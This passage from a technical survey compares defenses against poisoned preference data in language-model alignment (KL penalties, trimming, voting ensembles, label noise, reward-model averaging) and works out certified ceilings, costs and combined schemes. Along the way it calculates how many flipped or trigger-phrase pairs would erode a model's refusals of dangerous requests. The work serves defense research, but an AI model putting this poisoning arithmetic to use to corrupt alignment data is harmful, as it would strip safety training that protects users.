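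The methods are easier to compare on a single case. The case here is a dataset of 160,000 preference pairs in which either 9 or 1,600 are corrupted, and every penalty or budget must allow the model to learn the refusal lesson. For the two methods that need linear features, β is set to 0.27 and 88 percent of honest raters are assumed to favor the refusal, which gives the two-point lead that the lesson requires. The case assumes 384 features, as in the experiments of Yang and colleagues, with feature differences of length 1 spread evenly over all directions.

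| Method | Ceiling, 9 corrupted | Ceiling, 1,600 corrupted | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL budget of 2.9 nats | 25% | 25% | Limit holds on every prompt |
| KL penalty, bounded rewards | 0.19% | 0.19% | Clipped scores, exact optimum |
| KL penalty, linear reward | 0.0005% | No useful limit | Label flips only, even coverage, exact optimum |
| Trim-K | 0.01% | No useful limit | Label flips only, even coverage, log-linear policy |
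| Voting | Unanimous votes can't change | Unanimous votes can't change | Clean reference, separate shards |
| Randomized labels | 0.001%, averaged over training runs | 0.001%, averaged over training runs | Label flips only, made before the noise |

*Ceilings for a one-in-a-million behavior; own calculation. In the first two rows, one in a million is the reference model's rate. In the others, it is the rate after clean training.*

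| Method | Cost with 9 corrupted | Cost with 1,600 corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| KL budget of 2.9 nats | Refusals stop at 99% | The same |
| KL penalty, bounded rewards | Strong preferences all count alike | The same |
| KL penalty, linear reward | Only 384 fixed features | No guarantee to pay for |
| Trim-K | Fixed features, 9 pairs dropped | Fixed features, 1,600 pairs dropped |
| Voting | 19 models, 8,400 pairs each, all run at every token | 3,201 models, 50 pairs each |
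| Randomized labels | 160,000 labels worth 2,600 | 160,000 labels worth less than one |

*Own calculation.*

The ceilings in the linear-reward row come from the privacy argument of Zhang and colleagues and depend heavily on the number of features. With ten features instead of 384, nine flips could change a probability by only about 4 percent, but 1,600 flips could still multiply it by about 1,300.

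Trim-K has a higher ceiling than the same training without trimming, because its bound also has to cover the bias from dropping honest pairs.

With nine corrupted pairs, it is most useful to compare methods by the kind of corruption they cover. Nine flipped labels spread over a well-covered topic do little damage even without a guarantee. If 4,000 pairs concern dangerous requests, nine flips among them lower the refusal rate from 99.0 to 98.9 percent. Nine inserted pairs with a trigger phrase could do much more damage. The three methods that assume label flips don't cover inserted pairs, and voting covers them only where the models agree.

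With 1,600 corrupted pairs, most of the guarantees that compare the model with one trained on clean data either become empty or require giving up too much alignment quality. Voting remains possible for tasks that a model can learn from about 50 examples. The ceilings from the first two methods still hold, but they don't protect what the model learns about refusing dangerous requests. If 16,000 pairs concern such requests and the attacker flips 1,600 of them, refusals drop from 99 to 86 percent. If only 4,000 pairs do, the same number of flips lowers refusals to 4 percent, slightly below the reference model's rate. This calculation assumes the topic has its own feature, which makes the topic easy to isolate.

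### Combined defenses

Yang and colleagues tested trimming together with a pull toward the reference model's parameters. Under the targeted attack on 30 percent of the labels, the combination did only slightly better than the pull alone. To test whether the choice of pairs mattered, they kept the pull but dropped the same number of pairs at random. Random dropping was 0.009 nats worse than trimming by impact score under the targeted attack, but 0.009 nats better on clean data and 0.004 nats better against random flips. The impact score helps when the attacker favors high-impact pairs and slightly hurts otherwise.

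Adding trimming also helped little in another test, where the attacker flipped 20 percent of the labels in each of three datasets. Even when the defender allowed for flips in 32 percent of the data, trimming reduced the distance from the clean policy by only about 1 to 8 percent beyond what the pull achieved. Softer trimming moves the policy less when there is no attack. When the defender prepared for flips in 30 percent of a clean dataset, Soft-Trim-K moved the policy only 0.007 nats from the clean policy, compared with 0.018 for Trim-K. Yang and colleagues note that these distances don't directly measure response quality.

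Each voter in Ghitu and Wicker's experiments was a DPO model regularized with β = 0.1. They didn't vary β, so their results don't show whether a stronger penalty would have improved the certificates or merely kept the models from learning.

A stronger penalty could work well with voting, because a vote magnifies small majorities. If each of 20 models refuses 77 percent of the time and they vote independently, there is a 99 percent chance that at least 11 refuse. Each model then needs to multiply the odds of a refusal by only 64 instead of 1,900, so a one-in-a-million behavior can rise to only about 0.006 percent in any single model. But the vote also magnifies shortfalls, so if training stops when each model refuses 40 percent of the time, the group will usually comply. Voting with clipped rewards and a penalty chosen for this purpose appears to be untested.

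Adding noise to the labels doesn't interfere with a KL penalty, so a developer who also clips the rewards and trains to the optimum gets both guarantees. Jiang and colleagues tested noisy labels with DPO but didn't clip the rewards, so only the guarantee from the noise applied.

Averaging several reward models is another common precaution. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that as the number of reward models grows, the trained policy's true reward approaches that of a policy trained on the average of all such models. The gap shrinks with the square root of the number of models. Averaging cancels independent errors, but it doesn't remove the errors that reward models share because they were fitted to the same poisoned pairs.

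Splitting the data first would remove this problem for small attacks. Suppose a developer fits 100 reward models on separate shards of 1,600 pairs, clips each model's scores to a range of width R, and trains one policy on the average score with R/β = 7.5. Nine corrupted pairs can affect at most nine of the models, so they can shift the average by at most 9 percent of R. By the earlier argument about changed rewards, no response's probability can change by more than a factor of about four (1.4 nats in log-probability). This bound holds for any type of reward model, for inserted pairs as well as flipped labels, and for every response, not only those on which the models agree. Users would also wait for only one model to respond.

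Each reward model learns from a hundredth of the data, and the policy learns to refuse 99 percent of the time only if nearly all the reward models give refusals the highest score and compliance the lowest. The guarantee still depends on exact training, and apparently nobody has tested this combination. It would fail against 1,600 corrupted pairs, which could reach all 100 shards.
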